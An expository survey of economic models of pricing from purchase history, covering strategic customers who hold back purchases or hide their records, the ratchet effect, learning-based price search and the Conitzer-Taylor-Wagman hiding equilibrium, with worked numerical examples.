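# Strategic Customers and Sellers That Learn from Purchase History: Hiding, Holding Back and the Perils of Learning

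## Pricing from purchase history: the players, the terms and the simplest case

Purchase-history pricing means setting a customer's price based on what that customer bought or refused before. Economists usually call it behaviour-based price discrimination. *Behavior-Based Price Discrimination and Customer Recognition* (Fudenberg and Villas-Boas, 2005), a survey that uses this term, reports the practice in mobile telephone service, magazine subscriptions, banking and credit cards.

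The simplest case has one seller, one customer and two visits. A customer goes to an online shop for a month's supply of coffee, sees a price of $10 and buys. When she comes back a month later for the same coffee, the shop knows from its record of the sale that the coffee is worth at least $10 to her, and may try $12. If she had refused, the shop would have concluded that $10 was too much for her, and might have tried $6. The shop learns about what she will pay from her first choice, whether or not she intends it to. If she foresees this, she has a reason to consider the second price when she makes that choice. The shop then can't be sure whether a customer who refuses doesn't want the coffee at $10 or is holding out for a discount.

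Past purchases can also matter because a customer may have grown used to a product or may face a cost of switching to a rival. Most of the models leave these effects out, so a purchase changes only what the seller knows.

### The terms

A customer's *value*, written v, is the most she would pay for one unit. If v is $14 and the price is $10, she gains $4 by buying. The value is private, and unless stated otherwise it is the same in every period. Because it stays the same, last month's purchase helps the seller predict this month's. *Repeated Sales with Heterogeneous Buyer Sophistication* (Patel, Pountourakis and Taggart, 2025) describes a constant value as a reasonable approximation in many markets.

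A *myopic* customer buys whenever her value v is at least the price, ignoring how her purchase affects later prices. If v is $14, she buys at $10, then at $12, then at $13. A *strategic* customer takes the effect on later prices into account. Suppose she also values the product at $14, the price is $10 now, and she expects to pay $12 next month if she buys now and $6 if she refuses. Buying in both months gains her $4 and then $2, for a total of $6. Refusing now and buying next month gains her $8, so she refuses. Some papers call the two types naive and sophisticated, and others call the myopic customer truthful.

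The *discount factor* is the weight on next period's payoff relative to this period's, so it determines how much the later saving counts. The symbol is δ when the seller and customer share it and γ when it is the customer's alone. In the coffee example, buying is worth 4 + 2δ and refusing is worth 8δ, so the customer refuses only if δ is above two thirds. Customers may well be less patient than sellers. Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013), in *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, give the example of advertisers who want to reach people who have just looked at their products. The chance to reach them quickly loses its value, while the website selling the advertising space can wait for its money.

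*Commitment* is the seller's ability to bind itself to later prices or to a pricing rule. A contract to charge $10 in both months would remove the customer's reason to refuse. If the shop only promised $10, it would have a reason to try $12 once it had recorded the sale, and a strategic customer would expect that. Conitzer, Taylor and Wagman assume in *Who Benefits From Online Privacy?* that the seller cannot commit, while in the main model of *Conditioning Prices on Purchase History*, Acquisti and Varian (2001) assume that it can. Work on pricing algorithms also assumes commitment, and the seller typically announces its algorithm before the first offer. Many apparent disagreements between models result from this difference in assumptions.

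The coffee buyer fears the *ratchet effect*, in which a customer who reveals a high value faces higher prices afterwards. This makes customers reluctant to reveal a high value. Economists studied the effect before online shopping existed, in regulation, where a firm that beats its target this year can expect a harder one next year.

The seller and the customer each act on a guess about the other, so the models need a criterion for when their behaviour is consistent. Most use *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, which requires strategies to be best responses at every point in the game and beliefs to follow from Bayes' rule wherever possible.

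The following arrangement fails the test. Suppose customers' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the first price is 0.6, and everyone with a value of at least 0.6 buys. By Bayes' rule, the seller then believes that a buyer's value lies between 0.6 and 1 and a refuser's between 0 and 0.6, so its best second prices are 0.6 for buyers and 0.3 for refusers. A customer with a value of 0.65 would gain 0.05 in each period by buying at the first price, or 0.35 in the second period alone by refusing. Unless she is very impatient (δ below one sixth), she should refuse, so the supposed behaviour is not a best response and the arrangement is not an equilibrium.

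The words "wherever possible" are needed because Bayes' rule gives no answer if every customer is supposed to refuse and one buys. In that case, the definition that Patel and colleagues use lets the seller believe anything.

### Three ways to mislead the seller

*Holding back* means refusing a price below one's value in order to get lower prices later. Patel and colleagues call it strategic demand reduction, and Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2014), in *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, call it a lie. A customer who holds back goes without the product and loses v minus the price, which is $4 in the coffee example. This loss grows with her value, but the saving from a lower later price does not, as long as she would have bought at either the higher or the lower price. Customers whose value is only a little above the price are therefore the most tempted to hold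 back, while those who want the product most tend to buy anyway.

A customer who *hides* buys the product now but prevents the seller from linking the purchase to her, at a cost c that may be zero. Conitzer and colleagues mention erasing or blocking browser cookies (small files that let a website recognise a returning visitor), using a temporary email address, paying with a gift card bought for cash, and renting a postal box. The seller then cannot tell her from someone who refused to buy. Customers whose earlier purchase the seller can see are *identified*; all others, including buyers who hid, are *anonymous*.

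Hiding can have a drawback even when a customer spends no time or money on concealment. Acquisti and Varian point out that a returning customer who wants a new-customer discount has to give up the conveniences of being recognised, such as a checkout that already holds her address and card details.

She can also leave her purchases unchanged and *falsify other data* that the seller uses to set prices. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) covers models in which buyers pay a manipulation cost to change the features they report, and a seller that takes those features at face value charges too little. In *Privacy Can Arise Endogenously in an Economic System with Learning Agents* (Ananthakrishnan, Ding and colleagues, 2024), a buyer who sends a false signal can miss out on the product she prefers. Some data are much harder to fake than others. Acquisti and Varian observe that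 few people would move to another postcode for a cheaper book, but many might delete a cookie or put off a purchase.

### A seller without records

Judging what purchase records are worth requires knowing what a seller earns without them. Fudenberg and Villas-Boas use the same benchmark as Conitzer and colleagues. One seller faces many customers, whose total number is set to 1 so that quantities are shares of all customers. Each customer wants at most one unit in each of two periods. The product does not last from one period to the next, production is free, and customers' values for the product are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With so many customers, no single one can affect the seller's prices. If the seller keeps records, a customer's choice determines only which of the posted prices she gets.

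Without records, everyone gets the same price and nobody's choice today affects what she pays tomorrow. Even a strategic customer therefore buys whenever her value is at least the price. At a price p, the share of customers who buy is 1 − p, and the seller earns

$$p(1-p).$$

A higher price brings in more per sale but loses customers. The two effects balance where 1 − 2p = 0, which gives a price of 0.5. Half the customers buy, and the seller earns 0.25 per period. A buyer's gain ranges from 0, for a value of 0.5, to 0.5, for a value of 1. The average gain is 0.25, and half the customers buy, so customers as a group gain 0.125 per period. Over two periods, with the second discounted, the seller earns (1 + δ)/4 and customers gain (1 + δ)/8.

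If every customer had the product, it would be worth 0.5 per period in total. The seller gets 0.25 and customers get 0.125. The remaining 0.125 is lost because customers with values below 0.5 don't buy, even though the product costs nothing to make. A seller that knew every value could charge each customer their full value, sell to everyone and earn 0.5, twice the benchmark.

### What a seller could learn from a myopic customer

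With myopic customers, records bring the seller somewhat closer to that figure even in two periods. For the same crowd and no discounting, the seller's best opening price is 4/7, or about 0.57. In the second period it charges 0.57 again to those who bought and 0.29 to those who refused. Its total profit rises from 0.5 to 0.57, and customers' total gain falls from 0.25 to 0.22.

Acquisti and Varian analyze a version with two kinds of customer, in which pricing from purchase history can raise or lower welfare. Suppose half the customers value the product at $10 and half at $4. The best single price is $10, which earns an average of $10 per customer over two periods. With purchase records, the seller can charge everyone $10 at first and then offer $4 to those who refused, which raises the average to $12. High-value customers still pay $10 each time and low-value customers get the product once,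 so total welfare rises, but the seller takes all of the increase.

If the lower value rises to $6, the best single price is $6, everyone buys twice, and the seller earns $12. With records, it can earn $13 by opening at $10 and then dropping the price to $6 for those who refused. High-value customers then pay $4 more for each purchase, and low-value customers buy once instead of twice. The seller gains $1, while the average customer loses $4.

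With more periods, the seller can do far better by raising the price after the customer accepts and lowering it after she refuses. Robert Kleinberg and Thomson Leighton showed how little revenue the seller need lose in such a search in *The Value of Knowing a Demand Curve* (2003), which later won the IEEE Computer Society's Test of Time 2003 Award for opening up the study of learning from posted prices. Mohri and Muñoz Medina describe the method. The seller keeps an interval that must contain the customer's value, at first 0 to 1. Starting from the bottom of the interval, the seller raises the price in equal steps until the customer refuses. The new interval runs from the last price she accepted to the one she refused. The seller then squares the step size, which makes it much smaller, and repeats the process.

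For a myopic customer with a value of 0.7, the search goes like this:

| Interval | Step | Prices she accepts | Price she refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1/2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 1/4 | none | 0.75 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 1/16 | 0.5625, 0.625, 0.6875 | 0.75 |
| 0.6875 to 0.75 | 1/256 | 0.6914, 0.6953, 0.6992 | 0.7031 |

After 11 offers the seller knows her value to within 1/256. If it expects to make 200 offers in all, it stops searching and charges 0.699 for the other 189. It earns about 136.6, whereas a seller that knew her value exactly would have earned 140 and one that always charged 0.5 would have earned 100. The seller raises its price in small steps because a price slightly too high loses the whole sale, while one slightly too low loses only a little revenue. This search risks only one refusal per stage, and six stages are enough for a million offers.

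This search is less reliable with a returning customer, because she has a reason to lie about what she would pay. Amin and colleagues note that buyers in Kleinberg and Leighton's setting have no such reason, since each offer goes to a different buyer. Suppose the customer with the value of 0.7 refuses the opening price of 0.5. The search moves down to the interval from 0 to 0.5 and never offers her a price above 0.5 again. She gives up a gain of 0.2 once, and from then on pays at least 0.199 less than the price the search would have settled on. If she is patient and has many purchases ahead of her, she gains far more than she gives up. A better learning algorithm does not solve this by itself. Amin and colleagues argue that if she accepts only very low prices, an algorithm that learns faster will reach those prices sooner.

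### Two labels

Results on this problem fall into two linked groups. One, "hide and seek", takes its name from Conitzer, Taylor and Wagman's *Hide and Seek* (2012). In their model, customers decide whether to hide a completed purchase, and the seller sets prices knowing that some customers may have done so. The results concern who gains or loses as the cost of hiding changes.

"Perils of learning" refers to a wider family of results in which a seller that can learn from purchases earns less than one that cannot, because customers respond. The literature has no single name for these results. Juanjuan Zhang's *The Perils of Behavior-Based Personalization* (2011) uses "perils" for competing firms, while *The curse of knowledge*, by Laussel, Long and Resende, uses "curse" for a single seller. These results are connected to those on hiding because a customer who hides also prevents the seller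 from learning. If learning hurts the seller, the seller may want hiding to be easy.

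## Customers who hold back from buying: the two-period model

The simplest case in which learning hurts a seller has one seller, two periods and strategic customers. As before, there are many customers, and each wants one unit per period. The seller records who buys in the first period but can't commit to its second-period prices, and customers can't hide their purchases. Fudenberg and Villas-Boas solve this game in their survey, and Conitzer and colleagues use it as the opposite extreme to a market without records.

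The seller first posts one price, p, to everyone, and each customer buys or refuses. The seller then posts a price r to identified customers and a price q to those who refused. F(x) is the share of customers with values below x, so a seller without records earns x(1 − F(x)) at a price x. The model assumes that this revenue rises to a single peak, at a price p\*, and then falls. When values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, p\* is 0.5.

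### Solving the game backwards

The customers who buy in the first period are those with the highest values. If a customer's value is a dollar higher, her payoff from buying now rises by at least a dollar, while her payoff from waiting rises by at most δ dollars. So if one customer buys at p, everyone with a higher value buys too. Some cutoff value k therefore separates the customers who buy from those who refuse, and in the second period the seller knows which side of k each customer is on.

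**The price to identified customers.** Identified customers all have values of at least k, so the seller has no reason to charge them less than k. It would charge more only if k were below p\*, because raising the price beyond p\* loses more from missed sales than it gains from the remaining ones. In equilibrium k is above p\*, so the seller charges them r = k. The customer at the cutoff therefore gains nothing in the second period, which is the ratchet effect.

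The customers who refuse have values below k, so the seller offers them the price q that maximises its revenue from them, q(F(k) − F(q)). This price is always below k, and it is k/2 when values are evenly spread.

**The cutoff.** The customer with value k must be indifferent between buying now and waiting. If she buys, she gains k − p now and nothing later. If she waits, she gains k − q one period later. So

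$$k-p=\delta(k-q), \qquad\text{or}\qquad p=(1-\delta)k+\delta q.$$

The first price is a weighted average of the cutoff and the later discount price. The more patient the customers are, the closer the seller must set its first price to the discount price.

**The first price.** Each choice of p leads to one cutoff, so the seller can be treated as choosing k. Its total profit is

$$p\,(1-F(k))+\delta\big[k\,(1-F(k))+q\,(F(k)-F(q))\big].$$

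Replacing p with (1 − δ)k + δq makes most of the terms cancel, and leaves

$$k(1-F(k))+\delta q(1-F(q)).$$

This is what a seller without records would earn by charging k in the first period and q in the second, to customers who never wait. Such a seller earns the most in each period by charging p\*. Since q is always below k, the two prices can't both be p\*, so a seller that recognises customers always earns less than one without records.

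The formula also shows why the cutoff ends up above p\*. Raising k slightly above p\* barely lowers the first term, because revenue is flat at its peak, but it also raises q, which was too low, and so increases the second term.

### The equilibrium in numbers

With evenly spread values, the best cutoff is (2 + δ)/(4 + δ). The table gives the result for three discount factors.

| δ | First price | Cutoff and price to identified customers | Price to the rest | Profit with records | Profit without |
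|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.375 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

When δ is 1, the seller has to set a first price of 0.3, half the cutoff, to get a cutoff of 0.6. At a first price of 0.6, as shown earlier, customers with values just above 0.6 would refuse to buy.

The records do help in the second period. The seller earns 0.24 from identified customers and 0.09 from the rest, a total of 0.33, compared with 0.25 for a seller without records. But it earns only 0.12 in the first period instead of 0.25, because it sells to fewer people at a lower price. The first-period loss of 0.13 is larger than the second-period gain of 0.08.

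A customer with a value of 0.9 buys at 0.3 and gains 0.6. In the second period she pays 0.6 and gains another 0.3. Her total of 0.9 is more than the 0.6 she would get by waiting, and more than the 0.8 she would get from a seller without records, who would charge her 0.5 twice. The seller raises its price to her, but she pays 0.45 on average.

A customer with a value of 0.55 holds back. Buying at the first price of 0.3 would gain her 0.25, but the seller would then charge her 0.6 and she would not buy again. By refusing, she gets the product once, at 0.3 in the second period, and gains the same 0.25. Without records, she would have bought twice at 0.5 and gained only 0.1. With δ exactly 1 she is indifferent between buying and waiting, so the figures for that case are best read as the limit for very patient customers. At any lower δ, she strictly prefers to wait. If δ is 0.9, for example, the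 first price is 0.326 and the later discount price is 0.296, so buying gains her 0.224 and waiting gains her 0.229.

Customers as a group gain 0.325, against 0.25 without records. When δ is 1, no customer loses, and everyone with a value above 0.3 is better off. Total welfare also rises, from 0.75 to 0.775, because the seller now makes 1.1 sales per customer over the two periods instead of 1. With myopic customers, the same records raised the seller's profit and lowered the customers' gain, so the seller does worse here only because customers know how it will use the records.

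### Why a seller that can commit ignores the record

The seller's loss starts with the discount to customers who did not buy in the first period, and the higher price to past buyers follows from it. Suppose the seller announces a price of 0.5 to everyone in both periods, and customers believe it. Everyone with a value of at least 0.5 buys. In the second period, 0.5 is still the best price for those who bought, so the seller has no reason to raise it. But the seller now knows that the other customers' values are all below 0.5, and it can earn an extra 0.0625 by offering them a price of 0.25. Strategic customers anticipate this, and some with values a little above 0.5 wait for the discount. The cutoff for buying in the first period therefore rises, and only then can the seller earn more by charging past buyers a higher price.

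Conitzer and colleagues relate this to the Coase conjecture, Ronald Coase's argument that a seller of a long-lasting good can lose its market power because buyers wait for it to cut its price. The seller in this model can also lose early sales to its own later discount.

If the seller can fix p, r and q in advance, the customer at the cutoff is indifferent when k − p + δ(k − r) = δ(k − q), provided that r is not above k. Someone who buys in both periods then pays p + δr = k + δq in total. The seller's profit has the same formula as before, k(1 − F(k)) + δq(1 − F(q)), but the seller can now choose q freely instead of having to offer whatever discount is most profitable later. It sets both k and q to p\*, which it can do by charging everyone p\* in both periods, so it chooses not to use the purchase history.

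The price r does not appear in the formula, so a guarantee to past buyers alone would achieve nothing. The seller would collect the same total from them, split differently between the two periods, and would still be tempted to offer the discount. Fudenberg and Villas-Boas similarly observe that long-term contracts with individual customers make no difference in the two-period model if the seller can still offer new contracts later. Public list prices are a more useful form of commitment, and Acquisti and Varian point out that supermarkets and online shops post them. They add, however, that most discounts reach customers through coupons, which a list price does not restrain.

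The result dates from 1979, when Nancy Stokey showed that if a seller of a durable good can commit to its future prices, it should keep them constant. Hart and Tirole (1988), in *Contract Renegotiation and Coasian Dynamics*, reached the same conclusion for a seller that recognises its customers. Acquisti and Varian give a short proof for two kinds of customer and no discounting. Suppose again that half the customers value the product at $10 and half at $4. To use the history, the seller must sell twice to the first group and once to the second. It can charge the low-value customers $4 for their one unit. A high-value customer could imitate them and gain $6, so the seller must leave her at least $6 of the $20 that two units are worth to her. The seller therefore gets at most $14 from her, and at most $9 from the average customer.

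A flat price of $10 earns $10 per customer over the two periods, and a flat price of $4 earns $8. Using the purchase history earns $9, the average of the two. It earns the average whatever the two values and the sizes of the groups, so it can never earn more than the better flat price.

If this seller can't commit to its prices, high-value customers accept a first price slightly below $10 only with some probability in equilibrium. If they all accepted, the seller would infer that any customer who refused had a value of $4 and would cut its price to $4, so each high-value customer would have done better by refusing. If they all refused, the seller would learn nothing from a refusal and would keep the price at $10, so each would have done better by accepting. The seller earns less in this equilibrium than it would by committing to $10.

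### When the history does pay

Shops, airlines and banks spend heavily on tracking their customers, and Acquisti and Varian ask why, if the information is useless for pricing. The proof assumes that customers look ahead, discount the future at the same rate as the seller, value the product equally in both periods and know what it is worth to them. If one of these assumptions fails, history-based pricing can be profitable.

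**Myopic customers.** Suppose only some customers look ahead and the rest are myopic. The seller charges $10 at first, then offers $4 to anyone who refused. Myopic high-value customers pay $10 twice, while everyone else refuses at first and pays $4 once. If a share m of customers is myopic, the seller earns 4 + 8m dollars per customer, which is more than the $10 from a flat price only if m is above three quarters. Acquisti and Varian derive the general condition and add that the myopic customers could also be people who find avoiding tracking too much trouble.

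A large myopic group can also hurt strategic customers. If the low value is $6 instead of $4, a seller without records charges everyone $6, and a high-value customer gains $8 over the two periods. If enough customers are myopic for the seller to open at $10, a strategic high-value customer buys only once, at $6, and gains $4.

**Impatient customers.** A myopic customer in effect has a discount factor of zero, but a smaller gap in patience is enough to change the result. In *Behavior-Based Price Discrimination by a Patient Seller*, Bikhchandani and McCardle (2011) still assume that the seller can commit to its prices, but let its discount factor differ from the customer's. With evenly spread values and discount factors of 0.75 for the seller and 0.5 for the customer, the best plan is to charge 0.483 in the first period, then 0.542 to customers who bought and 0.424 to those who refused. The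 seller earns 0.445, under 2 percent more than the 0.4375 it would earn from a flat price of 0.5. Without commitment, the same seller earns 0.429, which is less than it would earn from the flat price.

Charging past buyers more makes sense only if they still value the product highly. In *Monopoly strategy with purchase-dependent preferences and endogenous preference change*, Lemarié and Vergari (2021) study products that customers need less after buying them. For example, a farmer who has sprayed a field has fewer pests left to kill, and a firm that has just had an audit has less to learn from another. In their model, a purchase multiplies the customer's value in the next period by a fraction α. If α is below one half, recognising past buyers raises the seller's profit, even though the seller can't commit to later prices.

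With α at one quarter and initial values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the seller charges 0.375 in the first period, and everyone with a value of at least 0.75 buys. In the second period it keeps the price at 0.375 for those who didn't buy and offers past buyers 0.1875, which all of them accept. Its profit is 0.281, compared with 0.25 if it can't tell the two groups apart. Buying in the first period earns a customer a discount, so customers have no reason to hide a high value. When α is above one half, the usual pattern returns, with higher prices for past buyers and lower profit for the seller.

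A customer's value can also change for reasons unrelated to purchases. Lemarié and Vergari cite work by Marco Battaglini in which it moves at random between a high and a low level. In that case, a seller that can commit does gain from using purchase history.

Acquisti and Varian focus mostly on a seller that uses purchase history to improve what it sells to returning customers. One-click checkout or personal recommendations can make the second purchase worth more to a customer than the first. The seller can profit from using the history if high-value customers care about such services more than others do.

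Suppose that half the customers value the first unit at $10 and half at $6, and that one-click checkout adds $4 to the value of the second unit for the high-value group and nothing for the other. The best flat-price plans earn $12 per customer, while selling two units to the high-value group and one to the rest earns $13. If the service added $4 for both groups, the seller would do better to sell both units to everyone, earning $16 per customer. Acquisti and Varian show that, in general, a service that both groups value equally never makes it profitable to separate them.

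The seller can collect the $13 in two ways. It can open at $10, keep that price for buyers and offer $6 to those who refused. Or it can open at $6 and charge $14 for the second unit with the service. If customers can hide a purchase, only the first plan works, because under the second a high-value customer would hide the first purchase and pay the introductory $6 again.

Acquisti and Varian mention possible evidence from Austan Goolsbee and Judith Chevalier, who found that Amazon's customers responded much less to price than those of Barnes & Noble's online shop. Personalised service might explain this, but so might many other differences between the shops.

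**Prices that signal quality.** A new product's price may also be the customer's best clue to its quality. In *Behavior-Based Pricing and Signaling of Product Quality*, Li and Zhang (2024) model a seller whose product is of either high or low quality, which customers learn only in the second period. A high-quality product costs more to make, and its seller can prove its quality by charging a first-period price so high that a low-quality seller would not want to copy it. Proving quality this way is expensive because the high price drives away customers.

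Purchase records reduce this expense because customers hold back. When customers expect a higher price after buying, first-period sales fall faster as the price rises. An imitator that charged a high price would sell very little, so the high-quality seller can deter it with a lower price than it would need without records. Suppose that everyone values the low-quality product at 0.1, that values for the high-quality one are spread evenly from 0.1 to 1.1, and that a high-quality unit costs 0.15 to make. Without records, the high-quality seller must charge 1 in the first period. With records, it can charge 0.53, and its profit rises from 0.31 to 0.36. If customers could see the quality from the start, records would reduce its profit by a tenth, as in the basic model. Li and Zhang find that records help when production costs are low enough and hurt when they are high. If the seller can commit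 to its later prices, records always help.

Other changes to the model can also overturn the result. Rochet and Thanassoulis, in *Intertemporal price discrimination with two products*, show that a seller of two products may want to offer both now or one of them later at a different total price, even if it can commit. In the basic model, the seller learns from a purchase only that the customer's value is at least k. Laussel, Long and Resende find very different results if the seller learns each past buyer's exact value.

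### Price cycles when new customers keep arriving

In a two-period model, the seller starts out knowing none of its customers, and the market ends after the second period. A real shop meets new customers all the time. Villas-Boas (2004), in *Price Cycles in Markets with Customer Recognition*, studies a seller that stays in business forever while customers come and go. Each generation of customers lives for two periods, so a young and an old generation are always in the market together. The seller recognises its past buyers but can't tell a newcomer from an old customer who chose not to buy last period, so it must offer both the same price.

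Fudenberg and Villas-Boas show that under these conditions the price to new customers can't stay constant. Suppose values are spread evenly and the seller always charges new customers the same price. If that price is above one third, a small cut raises profit, because it attracts extra buyers from both generations and loses revenue only on the young customers who would have bought anyway. If the price is one third or less, the seller gains by charging more for one period. Only young customers with high values then buy, and the rest buy a period later at the usual low price.

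The seller therefore alternates between a high and a low price for new customers. When δ is 0.4, the equilibrium looks like this:

| | Price to new customers | Price to past buyers |
|---|---|---|
| High-price period | 0.467 | 0.500 |
| Low-price period | 0.381 | 0.524 |

In a high-price period, young customers with values of at least 0.524 buy, and those with values from 0.381 to 0.524 wait. The price is low in the next period, so the customers who waited buy, along with many of the new generation. The seller then has a broad group of past buyers and few old customers who have not yet bought, so it returns to the high price. Past buyers always pay more than new customers, but they pay most when the price for new customers is low, because they first bought at the high price and that purchase revealed more about them.

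The seller would still be better off without the records. With δ at 0.4, a generation that always faced a price of 0.5 would bring in 0.35 over its two periods, with the second discounted. In the cycle, a generation brings in 0.344 if it arrives in a high-price period and 0.336 if it arrives in a low-price period. If the seller could also recognise a customer's age, it would earn even less. It could then offer a discount to old customers who had refused to buy when young, without extending it to newcomers, so more young customers would hold back. The two-period equilibrium would repeat for every generation, and each would bring in 0.327.

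As in the two-period model, a seller that could commit would charge 0.5 throughout. A seller that can't formally commit may still be able to sustain that price through its reputation. The result that prices cycle assumes that customers base their expectations only on the current stock of past buyers. If they also remember how the seller has behaved, a constant price can be an equilibrium, in which customers expect the price to continue as long as the seller keeps to it and expect the cycle to begin if the seller ever deviates. Fudenberg and Villas-Boas note that the threat of falling back into the cycle can be enough to keep the seller from using its records.

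## Customers who buy and hide the record: the Conitzer, Taylor and Wagman model

A customer who holds back goes without the product once to get a lower price later. If she can buy it and keep the purchase out of the seller's records, she gets both the product and the lower price. Conitzer and colleagues add this option to the two-period model and ask how the outcome depends on the cost of hiding. The seller still can't commit to second-period prices.

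### The timeline and why its order matters

The game has five steps:

1. The seller posts a first price, p, to everyone.
2. Each customer buys or refuses.
3. Each buyer decides whether to hide her purchase at a cost c. The cost falls in the second period, so she discounts it by δ.
4. The seller posts a price r to identified customers and a price q to anonymous ones. It can't tell which anonymous customers refused the first offer and which bought and hid.
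5. Each customer buys or refuses at the price for her group. Customers can't resell to one another.

A customer with value v who buys in both periods gains v − p + δ(v − r) if she stays identified and v − p + δ(v − q − c) if she hides. She is therefore better off hiding if the gap between the two second-period prices, r − q, is larger than c. She has to decide before she sees those prices, so she relies on her expectations.

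In the model, customers decide whether to hide before the seller sets r and q, so a price cut cannot change the decision of those who have already hidden. If the seller posted both prices first, nobody would hide at any positive cost, an outcome that Conitzer and colleagues call "both not realistic and not interesting". Suppose hiding costs 0.1 and the seller posts 0.6 for identified customers and 0.3 for anonymous ones. Every buyer would hide and pay 0.3. The seller would do better to lower r to just under 0.4, because buyers would then stay identified and pay almost 0.4. The same is true of any pair of prices that makes some buyers hide, since the seller can keep those buyers identified by lowering r to just under q + c.

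### Free hiding

If hiding costs nothing, every buyer hides. The seller charges p\*, the best single price, in both periods and earns what it would earn without records.

The proof first shows that identified customers can't expect a lower price than anonymous ones. If they did, no buyer would hide, so the identified group would consist of customers with high values and the anonymous group of customers with lower values who had refused to buy. The seller would then want to charge the identified group more, which contradicts the assumption. So r is at least as high as q, and a buyer who can hide for free loses nothing by doing so.

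If all buyers hide, the anonymous group in the second period contains every customer, as if the seller had kept no records, so the seller's best price is p\*. Buying in the first period then doesn't affect what anyone pays later, so customers buy whenever their value is at least the price. The seller's best first-period price is therefore also p\*.

The remaining case is an equilibrium in which some buyers stay identified. Buyers would stay identified only if r and q were equal, and the best price to charge everyone is p\*. But with some high-value customers missing from the anonymous group, p\* is too high for those who remain. For example, suppose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, everyone with a value of at least 0.5 buys, and half of the buyers hide. The anonymous group then contains the half of customers who refused to buy and the quarter who bought and hid. The seller's best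 price for this group is 0.375, so the identified buyers would have done better to hide too. The seller has a reason to charge the anonymous group less than p\* unless every buyer hides.

No customer pays r in this equilibrium. If a customer unexpectedly stayed identified, the seller could reasonably believe that her value was at least p\* and would charge her at least that much.

### Why hiding helps the seller and hurts customers

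In the model without hiding, some customers wait because they expect a discount for those who refused the first price. When buyers hide among the refusers, the seller can't give refusers a discount without also giving it to the hidden buyers. With evenly spread values and a price of 0.5, cutting the anonymous price to 0.25 would bring in 0.0625 from new customers but lose 0.125 on hidden buyers who would have paid 0.5. The seller therefore keeps the price at 0.5, and customers have no discount to wait for. The seller could not have credibly promised to ignore the records, but hiding commits it to doing so because it can't use information it doesn't have.

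Conitzer and colleagues show that a seller that could commit to future prices would announce p\* for everyone in both periods, whatever hiding costs, so nobody would have a reason to hide. Free hiding leads to the same prices and profit even if the seller cannot commit.

For customers, the result resembles a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each person's best choice leaves everyone worse off if they all make it. When δ is 1 and nobody can hide, the first-period price is 0.3, and the second-period price is 0.6 for identified customers and 0.3 for the rest. If only one customer, with a value of 0.9, can hide for free, she pays 0.3 twice instead of 0.3 and then 0.6, and her gain rises from 0.9 to 1.2. But if everyone can hide for free, the seller charges 0.5 in both periods and she gains only 0.8. A customer with a value of 0.4, who would have bought at 0.3 in the second period, now buys nothing.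 Customers as a group gain 0.25 when everyone can hide for free, compared with 0.325 when nobody can.

Each buyer who hides adds a high-value customer to the anonymous group, which gives the seller a reason to charge that group more. She ignores this effect because her own contribution to it is negligible. In slides on the paper, Conitzer and colleagues also compare the outcome to the tragedy of the commons, in which people overuse a shared resource, and to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can slow down every driver. Braess's paradox may be the closest match, because here too each person sensibly takes up a new option whose existence leaves everyone worse off.

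*Privacy and Mechanism Design* (2013), a survey, concludes from this and related models that privacy has a negative value for strategic customers, and calls the finding unambiguous. Customers are worse off when hiding is free than when it is impossible, but the equilibrium with a positive cost shows that not every reduction in the cost of hiding hurts them.

### The equilibrium when hiding costs something

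If c is positive but small, only some buyers hide. Conitzer and colleagues look for an equilibrium in which every buyer hides with the same probability, α. Since there are many customers, α is also the share of buyers who hide.

**The price gap.** Buyers hide with a probability between 0 and 1 only if they are indifferent, so the two second prices must differ by c, the cost of hiding. The share of buyers who hide adjusts until the gap equals c. If too few hid, the anonymous group would be mostly low-value customers who had refused to buy, so the seller would offer it a large discount and more buyers would want to hide. If too many hid, the discount would shrink and hiding would no longer be worth its cost.

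**The cutoff.** As in the model without hiding, everyone with a value above some cutoff k buys in the first period, and the seller charges identified customers r = k. It therefore charges anonymous customers q = k − c. The customer at the cutoff gains nothing in the second period if she has already bought, since she pays k if she stays identified and k − c plus the hiding cost if she hides. If she waits instead, she buys at k − c and gains c one period later. She is indifferent when

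$$k-p=\delta c, \qquad\text{or}\qquad p=k-\delta c.$$

New customers get an introductory price in both periods, δc below the cutoff in the first period and c below it in the second.

**The share who hide.** The price q must be the seller's best price for the anonymous group. With evenly spread values, this group contains the k customers who refused and α(1 − k) who bought and hid. The best price is half the size of the group, just as it was k/2 when the group contained only refusers. Setting this equal to k − c gives

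$$\alpha=\frac{k-2c}{1-k}.$$

**The seller's profit.** Substituting these prices into the seller's total profit gives

$$k(1-F(k))+\delta q(1-F(q))-\delta c\,\alpha(1-F(k)).$$

The first two terms are the same as in the model without hiding. The last term is the total that buyers spend on hiding. It reduces the seller's profit by the same amount, because the seller has to keep its prices low enough to compensate buyers for it.

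The formula also shows that the seller's profit is highest when hiding is free. The first two terms are largest when k and q both equal p\*, which happens only when c is zero, and the last term can only reduce the total.

### Why some buyers always stay identified

When c is positive, there is no equilibrium in which every buyer hides. If every buyer hid, the second-period price for anonymous customers would be p\*. A buyer would spend c on hiding only if she gained at least c from buying again at that price, so every first-period buyer would need a value of at least p\* + c. The seller would have to set a first-period price high enough to keep out customers with lower values, but it earns more by setting a lower price.

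When c is 0.1, δ is 1 and values are evenly spread, the seller can set a first price of 0.5 and get everyone with a value of at least 0.6 to buy and hide, and everyone else to wait. It then sells to 40 percent of customers in the first period and 50 percent in the second, always at 0.5, and earns 0.45. It would earn more, 0.461, by lowering the first price to 0.425. The lower price attracts customers with values between 0.525 and 0.6, who would not find hiding worthwhile if the anonymous price were 0.5. Some buyers therefore stay identified, and the anonymous price falls below 0.5.

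### One case worked through

With evenly spread values and δ equal to 1, a share k − 2c of all customers buys and hides. The seller's profit is then

$$k(1-k)+(k-c)(1-k+c)-c(k-2c),$$

which is highest at k = 1/2 + c/4. For c = 0.1, the cutoff is 0.525. Identified customers pay 0.525 in the second period, anonymous ones pay 0.425, and the first price is also 0.425.

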